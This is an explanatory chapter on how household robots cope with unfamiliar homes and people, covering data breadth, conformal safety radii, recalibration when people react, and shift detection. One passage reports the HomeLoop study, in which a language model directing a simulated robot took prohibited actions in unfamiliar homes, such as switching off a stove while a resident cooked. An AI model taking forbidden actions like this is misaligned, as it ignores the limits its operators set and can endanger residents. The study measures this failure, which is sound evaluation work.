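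Large networks can reach zero error on every group in the training data and still do badly on new examples from one of them. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that training such networks to minimise the loss on the worst group then brought little benefit. When they also stopped training early or penalised large weights, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three text and image tasks.

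In 2024, Joey Hejna and colleagues used group robustness to decide how much of each dataset to include when training one robot policy on many datasets. They reported that the resulting policies performed 38% better on average than policies trained with equal proportions. This is encouraging evidence that the method helps with mixing data, but weaker evidence that it protects against distribution shift, because the groups were whole datasets rather than kinds of people or homes.

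### Domain randomisation

Engineers can also generate new records instead of reweighting existing ones. In domain randomisation, they choose a range for each simulator property that might differ in reality, such as lighting, textures, friction and the weight of objects. Every training episode then uses values drawn at random from these ranges. The hope, as Paudel (2022) describes it in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, is that the real environment will be one of the variations the robot has already trained on.

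Training in simulation works well for a robot's own body because simulators model its physics fairly accurately. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained the controller that keeps its humanoid robot balanced entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel, and transferred it directly to real robots. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, and it was accurate to 1.5 cm on real images.

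Training on wider ranges makes a policy more cautious, as a larger radius does. At 1 metre per second, the household robot needs about 9 cm to brake on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and 51 cm on a wet one with a coefficient of 0.1. A policy that trains on both floors and cannot tell them apart has to leave 51 cm for braking everywhere. If the policy can remember how far the robot rolled the last time it braked, it can adapt to the floor the robot is on.

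More variations also bring diminishing returns. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulated benchmark of kitchen work, researchers trained a model on 17 simple tasks and tested it in ten kitchens that were not in the training data. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 39.6% when the number of training kitchens increased from 5 to 25, but only to 44.7% with 2,500. One reason may be that the 2,500 kitchens combined 50 layouts with 50 styles, so the model had seen only 50 different layouts.

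A randomised simulator varies only what its engineers thought to vary. Suppose they vary the simulated residents' height, walking speed and destinations, but program the residents to walk as if the robot were not there. Even a million simulated homes will then include nobody who cuts across the robot's path after learning that it always stops. The engineers can add that reaction, perhaps with a random strength, once they know it exists, but the simulator will still lack children who follow the robot around for fun. Widening the ranges doesn't help, because following the robot is not a more extreme value of any existing parameter.

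### Features that are stable across environments

Another approach is to look for cues that mean the same thing from place to place. Suppose that in one training home, 90% of hallway images with the light on show a person, because the residents turn it on when they walk through. In a second home, where the light stays on all evening, the figure is 30%. In both homes, an upright shape with legs is a person 95% of the time. A detector that relies on the light does well in the first home and badly in the second, so the engineers want training to discard the light as a cue.

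Such methods need training data labelled with the environment each example came from. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for an internal description of the image for which the same final rule works best in every training environment. It assumes that a relation that holds in all the training environments will also hold in new ones. The domain adaptation methods that Paudel describes also need images from the place where the robot will work, though these images often need no labels. These methods make old and new homes look alike to the robot, which can make it perform worse, as in the family gathering example.

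If both training homes had residents who turned the light on and off, the relation between light and people would look stable, so the method would keep it. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that even for simple linear models, the method typically needs more training environments than there are misleading features. For more complex models, they found that it can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, even though it was meant for cases where they differ. Also in 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many such methods on seven image datasets. When they tuned ordinary training as carefully as the other methods, none beat it by more than one point on average.

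Recent robot models get useful features mostly from extra pre-training, the general training that comes before training on specific tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a pre-training method designed to improve these features. On long tasks in unfamiliar conditions, a model trained this way scored 82.5%, counting completed steps, compared with 47.5% for a model without the extra pre-training. Each task had only ten trials. The comparison also does not show whether the features were stable across environments or the model had just learned more, so it does little to support invariance as a principle.

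### More homes and more objects

The simplest preparation is to collect data in more places. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of doing this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They recorded people using hand-held grippers to pour water and place a computer mouse on its mat, trained policies by behaviour cloning on different amounts of the data, and tested them on a real robot in new places with new objects. The study used over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials across these and two further tasks. To limit bias, the testers ran several policies from the same starting positions in random order.

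Performance depended much more on the number of different places and objects than on the number of demonstrations. With one object per environment, performance stopped improving after about 50 demonstrations per environment. Once the data covered 16 environments, recording four objects in each instead of one made almost no difference. This matches the formula for clustered samples, in which more frames from the same home soon add almost nothing.

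The distance from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number X of environment–object pairs:

1 − score ≈ β · X^(−a)

For the mouse, Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, and their policy with 32 pairs scored 0.933. Together, these scores give a value of about 0.5 for a, so the shortfall halves when the number of pairs roughly quadruples. They fitted the curve to only six points, too few to tell whether the shortfall tends to zero or to a fixed minimum. If the minimum is above 0.01, the policy will not reach 0.99 with any amount of this kind of data.

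With 32 pairs, policies for the four tasks succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in eight unseen environments. The rates varied between environments, with a standard deviation of 19 points for pouring. Treating each environment as one example gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 100% for that task. The policies gained breadth from the 32 environments and also from starting with a vision network already trained on a huge collection of ordinary images. Training a network of the same size from scratch on the robot data reduced the pouring score from 0.90 to 0.03.

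### General-purpose models in unseen homes

Lin and colleagues trained one policy per task. Physical Intelligence applied the same idea to a general model in *π0.5* (2025), using about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In mock homes the model had not seen, its performance generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, with the number of training examples held constant. The company also tested it in three real homes, on putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. These scores measured progress, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50%. The company reports consistent success, but three homes are a very small sample.

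In September 2026, Figure tested a robot running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure collected the training data for these tasks in other places, kept all the test objects out of training, and used one fixed version of the model per task. It also reports that a trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole job, such as putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, without any intervention for safety. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), gives 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%, and describes the evaluation as blind.

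An otherwise identical model that was not pre-trained on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in only 9% of trials. This comparison is the most informative part of the study because both versions learned the tasks from the same data. The success rate is harder to interpret. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time at tidying 14 toys must handle about 96% of individual toys correctly, if its errors are independent. With an average of 14 trials per home, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about ±5 points if trials are independent, and ±7 if outcomes in the same home have a correlation of 0.1. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures without independent peer review.

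The highest published rate is for a narrower task. In *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the start-up Sunday reports that its wheeled robot folded and stacked clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) in unseen homes. Before the test, Sunday fixed the grading rules and chose which garments counted, excluding socks and underwear. Its own annotators graded every attempt, and a second annotator checked each grade. At this rate, the robot would still fail on at least one garment in about one in six baskets of twenty garments.

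The stated standard error of 0.3 points assumes that the 785 attempts are independent, but garments folded in the same bedroom share a bed, a lamp and a robot position. According to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026), Sunday Robotics had tested the robot for months in employees' homes and Airbnbs, neither of which is a random sample of the homes it plans to sell to.

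Figure's 56% and Sunday's 99.1% aren't directly comparable, because a trial was a whole room for Figure and a single garment for Sunday. Success rates are much lower across a wide range of tasks. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a model attempted 20 tasks on real robots, ten times each, without task-specific training. After training on 14,618 hours of robot data, it succeeded in 20.0% of trials. Adding 45,900 hours of first-person video of people raised this to 30.5%, and the number of tasks with at least one success rose from 10 to 16. With the total amount of data fixed, giving robot data a larger share of each training batch raised success on the harder tasks from 19% to 27%.

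Broad pre-training does not guarantee robustness. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared four models on four real tasks. Physical Intelligence's π0 succeeded in about 72% of trials in familiar conditions, and its success rate fell by about 13 points with unseen objects. The rate for ACT, a smaller model without broad pre-training, fell from 48% to 5%. But OpenVLA and RDT-1B, which also had broad pre-training, succeeded in only about 13% of trials even in familiar conditions.

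Testing in several homes can also reveal harm that testing in one home would miss. In *HomeLoop* (2026), the language model Gemma directed a simulated robot and household devices. Of the 11 tasks it had passed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one of ten other homes. A model that succeeds in 85% of homes will usually fail in at least one out of ten, so this result alone does not show that Gemma does badly in new homes. The more worrying result is that Gemma took prohibited actions in 15 episodes in the new homes and in none in the main house. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

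### Whether breadth removes the shift

If the manufacturer draws its training homes at random from the homes it will sell to, a new customer's home is another draw from the same distribution. Its wallpaper may be new to the robot, but unfamiliar wallpaper is ordinary in that distribution. There is therefore no shift when each home is treated as one sample, and adding training homes only enlarges the sample. The images from a single home are still as far from the training distribution as ever, but the number of training homes affects how much that shift harms the robot.

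Sunday measured this harm by pre-training models on different amounts of data, then giving them all the same further training in its own rooms. Without pre-training, the model succeeded in 96% of attempts under familiar conditions and 14% under unfamiliar ones. With an eighth of the pre-training data, the rates were 100% and 90%, and with all of it both were 100%. Each rate comes from 50 attempts, so the true failure rate behind a perfect score could be as high as 6%. Physical Intelligence found something similar with π0.5. A version trained on data from the test homes did about as well as the one trained in 104 other locations, which suggests that most of the remaining errors had causes other than unfamiliar homes.

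Alper Canberk, a researcher at the robotics company Sunday, told WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* that the difference is "whether the model is learning transferable structure or simply exploiting familiarity". The tests above cannot fully distinguish the two, because a robot that has learned how cloth folds will succeed in a new bedroom, but so will one that has seen a very similar bedroom. Their performance differs in conditions unlike anything in training, where the perturbation benchmarks found that even π0.5 could lose a third or more of its success rate.

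Random sampling also reaches rare conditions slowly. Suppose there are 100 unusual features, such as a stairlift or a glass door, and each occurs independently in one home in 1,000. After the manufacturer has collected data in 100 homes, the next home still has about a 9% chance of containing a feature that none of them had. After 1,000 homes, the chance is about 4%. Real homes also have features much rarer than these, which may be one reason Lin and colleagues found a slowly falling power law instead of a quick drop to zero.

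Collecting data in more homes covers differences that exist before the robot arrives. Much of this variety now comes from recordings of people, which show many different beds, towels and kitchens but probably very few people sharing a hallway with a robot. Tests in unseen homes don't fill this gap, because they measure whether the robot finishes its chores, not how a family behaves after living with it for a month.

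## Prediction sets for human motion when behaviour shifts

A robot will sometimes be wrong about where a person is about to walk, however many homes it has trained in. Its engineers can measure how large its errors usually are and make it leave that much room. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, is a way to choose this margin. It turns any predictor, good or bad, into one that outputs a set containing the true outcome at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The method needs a weaker assumption than i.i.d. data, but people can break that assumption too by changing their behaviour.

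### Choosing a safety radius

Suppose the household robot predicts that anyone it meets in the hallway will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed for the next three seconds. The engineers pick 99 customers' homes at random and film one person walking past the robot in each. They then use split conformal prediction, so called because it keeps these calibration paths separate from the data that trained the predictor:

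1. For each path, measure the distance between the person's actual position y_t and the predicted position ŷ_t at every moment t. The largest of these distances is the path's score, s = max over t of ‖y_t − ŷ_t‖.
2. Sort the N scores and choose a miss rate α. The safety radius r is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For N = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th.
3. For the next person, draw a circle of radius r around each predicted position. Together the circles form a tube, and the person's whole path stays inside it with probability at least 90%.
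4. Plan a route that keeps the robot outside the tube, with enough extra room for both bodies.

If r is 0.6 m and the robot and the person are each half a metre wide, the planner keeps the robot's centre 1.1 m from each predicted position. A person who strays up to 0.6 m from the prediction is still at least 0.5 m away, centre to centre, so they don't touch. A narrow hallway may have no route that keeps this distance, in which case the robot freezes, as it did with other cautious planners.

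*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof as a short argument about ranks. The 99 old scores and the new one form a list of 100. If nothing distinguishes the new score from the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 90th smallest old score only if it is among the ten largest in the list, which has probability 10%. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the predictor, so a bad predictor still gets 90% coverage, but with a larger radius.

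Low miss rates require many paths. For α = 0.1 and eight paths, the formula sets the radius to the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores, so the radius cannot be finite. The minimum is 9 paths for a 10% miss rate, 99 for 1% and 99,999 for 1 in 100,000. At 20 encounters a day with a 10% miss rate, somebody leaves the tube about twice a day, though this need not lead to a collision.

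### Exchangeability

The rank argument requires only that the scores be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data can depend on each other. Suppose the engineers film 100 encounters in one family's home over a month, set one aside at random and calibrate on the other 99. All 100 share the same hallway and the same people, so they are strongly correlated relative to the population of homes. But because the encounter set aside was chosen at random, the tube contains it with probability 90%. The recording can therefore be enough to calibrate a robot for that one home, even though it counts as a single example of homes in general.

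The same recording is not a reliable basis for prediction sets in the house next door, and recordings from several homes may not be enough either. If the engineers film 11 encounters in each of nine homes, a path from a tenth home comes from the same population as the other 99, but it is the only one with no other path from its own home. The 100 paths are therefore not exchangeable, and if families differ a lot, the real coverage in new homes can be well below 90%.

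When encounters happen can also matter. The encounter the engineers set aside came from the same month as the rest, but the robot will use its radius in later months. If the residents have learned by then that the robot always stops for them, the newest score is no longer interchangeable with the old ones.

### What the 90% is an average over

The 90% is partly an average over calibration samples. Feldman and colleagues note that for one sample of independent scores, the coverage follows a beta distribution. With 99 calibration paths and a target of 90%, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points. If many teams each calibrated a robot this way, about 6% of the robots would have a true miss rate above 15%.

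Engineers who want a guarantee for the specific radius they computed can calibrate for a lower miss rate than they need. With 1,000 independent paths, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. To guarantee at most 10% misses, they calibrate for 6.1%, which means using the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st. With fewer than 150 paths, the margin exceeds 10 points and this method gives no finite radius.

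The 90% is also an average over people and situations. Suppose 5% of encounters are with toddlers and 95% with adults. A tube that every toddler leaves still has 90% coverage if 5.3% of adults leave it. A toddler's parents could not learn from the guarantee that the robot's safety radius is useless for their child. The engineers can calibrate a separate radius for toddlers, but then they need enough toddlers' paths and a robot that can tell toddlers from adults.

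In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) apply conformal prediction to whole-body motion. Their network predicts how each joint will move and gives a 95% range for its position at each future moment. They tested it on several motion datasets, including three of people working with or near robots. Each range has its own 95% target, so the chance that a person stays inside all of them can be much lower. For one coordinate at 25 future moments, that chance would be 28% if the misses were independent, though real misses tend to occur together. The score in the hallway example avoids this problem because it uses the largest deviation along the whole path.

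The test also ensured exchangeability, because Hossain and colleagues shuffled one pool of recorded clips before using 512 of them for calibration and another 1,024 for evaluation. Good coverage on those clips shows that the method works as intended, but it is weak evidence of coverage for people recorded elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues say that when data shift or depend on each other over time, the conformal step gives only "empirical calibration", without an unconditional guarantee.

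### How much coverage a shift can cost

Let P be the distribution of scores during calibration and Q the distribution in use. If leaving the tube counts as a loss of 1 and the new encounter is independent of the calibration data, the total variation bound gives

miss rate ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

With a target miss rate of 10% and a distance of 0.05, the actual miss rate can be as high as 15%. Suppose that grandchildren come to stay, account for 5% of encounters and always leave the tube, while everyone else behaves as before. The miss rate is then 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%.

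A more general theorem, which Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published in 2023, leads to a larger figure:

miss rate ≤ α + (N / (N + 1)) · (2·TV − TV²)

For N = 99 and the same distance, this is about 19.7%. The proof compares the list of scores before and after the new score swaps places with an old one. A swap changes two entries, so the distance counts almost twice. The theorem is useful when the calibration scores themselves come from different distributions. If they all come from P, the simpler limit of 15% applies, and 19.7% is more pessimistic than necessary.

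This distance compares only the scores, not the camera images from two homes. New wallpaper increases the distance only if it changes how much people's motion differs from the robot's predictions, so the distance may be small even when every image looks unfamiliar.

The engineers still have to know the distance, which requires scores from the new home. These are easier to collect than labelled images, because three seconds after each prediction the robot can usually see where the person went. After 200 encounters, or about ten days, the engineers could estimate the robot's miss rate in that home to within about 5 percentage points.

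### Adjusting the radius after each miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 that a system should use this feedback continuously. In their method, adaptive conformal inference, the robot calculates its radius from a working miss rate α_t, which it updates after every encounter:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is still the target, err_t is 1 if the person left the tube and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which enlarges the next tube. Each encounter without a miss raises the rate by 0.001, which allows a slightly smaller tube.

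The method has a guarantee that makes no assumption about the data. After T encounters, the difference between the average miss rate and the target is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

To prove this, we first show that the working rate α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If α_t falls below zero, the radius is infinite, so nobody can leave the tube and the rate rises again. If α_t goes above 1, the tube is empty, so every encounter counts as a miss and the rate falls. Summing the updates shows that the average miss rate minus the target equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT), and the limits on the working rate then give the bound.

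With a step size of γ = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.1, the average miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 encounters and within 0.9 points after 10,000. At 20 encounters a day, that is 50 days and 500 days. A step size of 0.1 would reduce the gap at 1,000 encounters to at most 1 point, but two misses in a row would then make the radius infinite.

Like the regret bounds for online learning, the guarantee holds even against an adversary, but it covers only the long-run average. Suppose a child runs outside the tube whenever it is finite, and the robot always calculates its radius from the same 99 scores. After 11 misses in a row, the working rate is 0.001, too low for any finite radius, so the robot stops for nine encounters while the rate climbs back to 0.01. On the next encounter it uses the largest of the 99 scores as its radius, the child runs outside that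 too, and the robot stops for another nine. The long-run miss rate is exactly 10%, as the theorem guarantees, but the child leaves the tube every time the robot moves.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object to adaptive methods because a guarantee about the average over time doesn't ensure safety at any particular moment. The method also depends on observing whether each person left the tube. A robot that loses sight of people when they turn a corner would have to leave out those encounters, so the guarantee would not cover them.

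### Adding a margin in advance

Robust conformal prediction enlarges the tube before any miss occurs. Engineers assume a limit on how far the distribution can shift and choose a radius that works for every distribution within that limit.

If engineers expect a total variation distance of at most 0.05, they calibrate for a miss rate of 5% instead of 10% and use the 95th of the 99 scores. This covers a few people who behave in a completely new way. If they expect a distance of 0.10 or more, no finite radius is large enough. If everyone may stray up to 10 cm further than before, they keep the 90th score and add 10 cm to it. They can combine the two corrections, and the Lévy–Prokhorov metric, which Rahaman and colleagues use, allows for both kinds of shift in a single measure of distance.

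A margin large enough for every possible shift would often stop the robot. Rahaman and colleagues reduce the margin by making the calibration data resemble the current conditions. They assume the robot can observe something that indicates which distribution it is facing, such as traffic density or visibility. For the household robot, this might be the number of people at home. A generative model, trained on recordings from several conditions, produces synthetic prediction errors for the value the robot observes. The robot calibrates its radius on these errors and adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

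The test used a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, in ten settings that differed in where the obstacles were heading. The model learned from five of the settings. When the robot followed a single plan made at the start, calibration on old data led to frequent collisions, and calibration on synthetic data without a margin led to some collisions. With the margin, the robot was almost always safe, and its prediction sets reached the target coverage of 90% in all ten settings. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when coverage was poor, because the robot could use new observations to correct for a bad prediction before it caused a collision.

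The test was fairly easy because four of the five settings the model had not seen lay between ones it had. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. For a new setting, the robot needs some data either from that setting or from similar ones. The observed quantity must also capture the differences that matter, since two families of four can walk through a hallway very differently. The method doesn't yet cover people who respond to the robot's plans, which the researchers leave for future work.

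### Recalibration when people react to the robot

A robot that changes its radius also changes its route, and people may then walk differently around it. This is the circular problem of performative prediction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address it by treating each new policy as a shift of limited size. They divide the robot's operation into episodes, each with a fixed policy:

1. Start with a radius r₀ large enough to be safe, and plan a route with it.
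2. Follow this route many times and record the people's paths. Calculate the radius q that would have been right for them, with the Hoeffding correction described above.
3. Before changing the route, work out how far the change could move people. The method assumes a constant β such that if every command to the robot changes by at most one unit, nobody's position changes by more than β.
4. Choose the next radius so that it is at least q plus β times the largest change in the commands, then plan the next route with it and repeat from step 2.

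The last step is itself circular, because the next route depends on the next radius. One solution is to try different radii until the condition holds. A quicker one assumes that the planner's commands change by at most L for each metre of radius. A change of radius from r_j to r then moves people by at most κ|r − r_j|, where κ = βL, so the condition becomes

r ≥ q + κ|r − r_j|

If q is smaller than the old radius and κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

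r = (q + κ r_j) / (1 + κ)

This solution lies between q and the old radius, so the robot moves the radius part of the way towards the value based on the latest data. If q is larger than the old radius, the solution is (q − κ r_j)/(1 − κ), which is larger than q.

An example shows why moving part of the way is safer. Suppose people in the hallway keep to their predicted paths when the robot stays far away but step aside when it comes close, so that a robot using a radius of r metres needs a radius of 1 − 0.25r metres. This is the opposite of the earlier clearance model, in which people's paths varied more when the robot left more room. If the robot starts with a radius of 2 m, 0.5 m would have been enough for the recorded paths. But if it switches straight to 0.5 m, it passes much closer to people, they step aside further, and it needs 0.875 m. With κ = 0.3, the formula gives 0.85 m, which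 is more than the 0.79 m then needed. After the next episode, the radius falls to 0.80 m, which is almost exactly the radius needed.

For each episode, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove with confidence 1 − δ over the recorded paths that the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − α, if the planner can find a route. They used δ = 0.05 in their studies, and at that value the union bound gives no guarantee for 20 episodes together. A manufacturer could fix this by lowering δ to 0.0025, which for 1,000 paths means using the 955th smallest score instead of the 939th.

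### The simulated car and pedestrian

The method was tested on a simulated car that drives past a pedestrian for five seconds. The pedestrian walks in a straight line except for a push away from the car, which grows stronger as the car gets closer. The predictor deliberately leaves out this push. The target was 90% coverage, and each episode had 1,000 runs.

With the enlarged radius, coverage stayed at the target throughout, while the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78. Recalibrating without the enlargement gave near-zero coverage in early episodes, but coverage recovered once the radius settled. Two other rules, which never updated their calibration, used radii of about 0.54. These let the car take a more efficient route, but coverage also fell to near zero.

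These results are strong evidence that recalibration alone can fail badly when people react, at least for one kind of reaction. They are weaker evidence about safety, because coverage here is how often the pedestrian stayed inside the tube, and the score counts deviations in any direction. The simulated push always points away from the car, so a pedestrian who left the tube was often moving out of danger. A harder test would include pedestrians who speed up to cross in front of the car.

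The researchers also simulated a small drone flying among five others. The enlarged radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m over five episodes, with coverage above 90%. But even the versions of the method without the enlargement had no collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions among similar drones, so a change in one drone's policy had little effect on them.

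The drone study also calculated a radius for each of the five neighbours and used the largest. This gives each neighbour at least 90% coverage, but guarantees only 50% coverage for all five at once, because the five permitted 10% miss rates add up. Scoring each run by the largest deviation of any neighbour would restore the 90% guarantee for all five.

### What the guarantee requires

The constant β is the hardest requirement to meet. Like the convergence theorem for retraining, it requires that people's reactions have no thresholds. But if the robot drives 5 cm further to the left, someone who was going to pass it on the left may now pass on the right, a metre from the path they would have taken.

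Even when β exists, its calculated value can be far too large. The paper's formula assumes that every small effect grows at each step, so β increases exponentially with the length of the plan. For the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a β of about 190 as long as the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 m apart. According to this bound, changing the car's speed by 1 metre per second could shift the pedestrian's position by 190 m. But the push is never faster than 1 metre per second and lasts five seconds, so no change in the car's driving could shift that position by more than 10 m.

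Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is too cautious for plans of even moderate length. They suggest estimating the constants from data instead, by trying several radii and taking the steepest response. The estimate can be wrong, which lowers the confidence in the guarantee. Estimating the constants for real people would also require experiments, such as the comparison of two clearances in randomly chosen homes, and these would need to find the strongest reaction of any individual, not the average.

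The method also needs a safe start. A starting radius of 2 m is probably safe in a hallway, but it leaves a household robot no room to pass anyone. The robot would wait every time, so its first episode would show only how people walk past a stationary robot.

The proof also assumes that the robot carries out a fixed list of commands regardless of what people do. A household robot should brake when somebody steps in front of it, which violates this assumption. The drone study used this kind of feedback, so the proof does not strictly apply to it.

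A separate theorem shows that the radius settles if κ is below 1/3, because each episode multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). The drone study used κ = 0.6, which makes this worst-case factor 3, but the radius still settled, probably because the worst case arises only when the radius has to grow. When the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 in this study. The safety guarantee does not require κ to be below 1/3.

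Neither study involved real people, and collecting the data from them would be slow. Recording 1,000 runs in one home would take 50 days at 20 encounters a day, and the family may get used to the robot in that time. A fleet in 1,000 homes could record that many in an hour, but the recordings would show only people's first reactions to the new policy, and the coverage would be an average over homes.

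### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but without calculating in advance how far people might move. Their robot starts with no safety margin, records what happens, calculates a new margin and adjusts the current one most of the way towards it. It stops recalibrating when the margin hardly changes. The guarantee applies only to that final state, and only if the process converges.

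They compared this with a single calibration that used the same total number of recorded runs, in simulations of two and three vehicles that avoid each other. A third version also retrained the predictor in each round. "Missed" is the share of predictions that were off by more than the margin, and "success" means reaching the goal in time without a collision.

| Vehicles and target | Method | Missed | Collisions | Success |
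|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at most 15% missed | Single calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, at most 10% missed | Single calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. Ignoring reactions can therefore err in either direction. Coverage and collisions were also only loosely connected. With three vehicles and a single calibration, 40.4% of predictions missed, but only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision.

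Repeated calibration corrected most of the error, although 11.0% is still slightly above the target. The share of missed predictions is also a more lenient measure than the guarantee, which requires the margin to hold at every moment of a run for a given number of steps ahead. A single bad moment makes the whole run a failure under the guarantee but adds very little to the share of missed predictions, so even 7.1% does not prove that the guarantee held.

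With three vehicles, the version without retraining met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit let it continue. A manufacturer that stopped after the fourth round would have wrongly concluded that the process was stable.

Their method does not need β, but it gives no guarantee in the early rounds. In the two-vehicle simulation, vehicles without a safety margin collided in 43% of runs. A household robot could not collect its first round of data that way, so it would have to start with a large margin, as in the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, or do its early rounds in a simulator whose residents react as real ones do.

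## Detecting unfamiliar conditions, falling back and retraining

A manufacturer can train its robot in more homes and give it wider safety margins, but some customers will still live in conditions that neither measure covers. Once in use, the robot can look for signs of unfamiliar conditions, act more cautiously when it finds them, and send back data for training the next version.

### Which unfamiliar inputs matter

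A robot that stopped whenever it saw something unfamiliar, such as new wallpaper, would often stop needlessly. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should ask how an unfamiliar input affects the whole system. If a delivery drone fails to recognise a rare bird in the distance, it will probably still fly safely, but the same mistake about a nearby tree could make it crash.

How long an error lasts also matters. If the household robot misses a person in one video frame and finds her in the next, it loses a thirtieth of a second. In a hallway too dark for its camera, it may miss her in every frame, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre in 15 frames. The detector's confidence is a poor warning, because image classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong labels for unfamiliar images.

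### Using failures as evidence of shift

Farid and colleagues built a test that responds only to harmful changes, which they define as those that raise the policy's expected cost above its level in training. They first train a policy with a PAC-Bayes bound, which guarantees with 99% confidence that the policy's expected cost in the training conditions is at most C̄. The robot then completes n episodes in the new conditions, with an average cost of Ĉ.

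Suppose there is no harmful shift. The expected cost in the new conditions is then also at most C̄, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability p of an average cost as high as Ĉ:

p ≤ exp(−2nτ²), where τ = Ĉ − C̄, or 0 if Ĉ is below C̄

If this limit is below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, the robot reports a shift. In a second version of the test, the robot reports a shift if Ĉ exceeds C̄ by more than √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)). If C̄ holds with confidence 1 − δ, this version raises a false alarm with probability at most δ + δ′.

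A mirror-image test can classify the new conditions as harmless, and if neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown". Clearing a home this way is slow. If the robot is known to fail in at least 5% of training episodes and δ′ is 0.04, it must complete about 640 episodes in the new home without a failure before the home can be cleared.

A large shift can be detected within a few attempts. Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs, with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%, and then gave it bowls. If the arm fails with the first two bowls, the p-value is at most 3.9%, below the 5% threshold for reporting a shift. The tests reported a shift after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. But these counts come from checking after every attempt, which makes false alarms more likely than the 5% threshold suggests.

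They also compared the test with two common detectors that use only the network's outputs. In one set of simulated obstacle courses, a drone's expected cost was almost the same as in training, but the two detectors reported unfamiliar conditions in 100% and 98.6% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the new test. On a real drone, the new test detected a strong wind from a fan, which the drone's depth images could not show. But after ten flights between more closely spaced obstacles, the limit on p was still 19%, so the test was inconclusive.

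The main drawback for a household robot is that it has to fail before the test can work. If the guaranteed failure rate is 10% and the rate in a new home is 30%, the robot would typically need 38 trips, including about 11 failures, to reach the 5% level. If the rate in the new home is 15%, it would need about 600 trips and 90 failures, which takes a month at 20 trips a day. That may be tolerable if a failure means leaving a towel in the wrong room, but not if it means colliding with a person. Farid and colleagues suggest that future versions use predictions of the robot's performance instead of waiting for actual results.

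### Warnings before a task fails

Other detectors try to predict a failure while the robot is still working. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which combines two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, using a fixed network with random weights and a second network trained to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network's errors are larger on observations unlike those it was trained on.

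FIPER also has the policy propose many alternative sequences of movements for the same moment and measures how scattered they are. If half go to the left of a table and half to the right, the policy has two good plans, but if they scatter in many directions, it probably has none. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals have been high over the last few moments.

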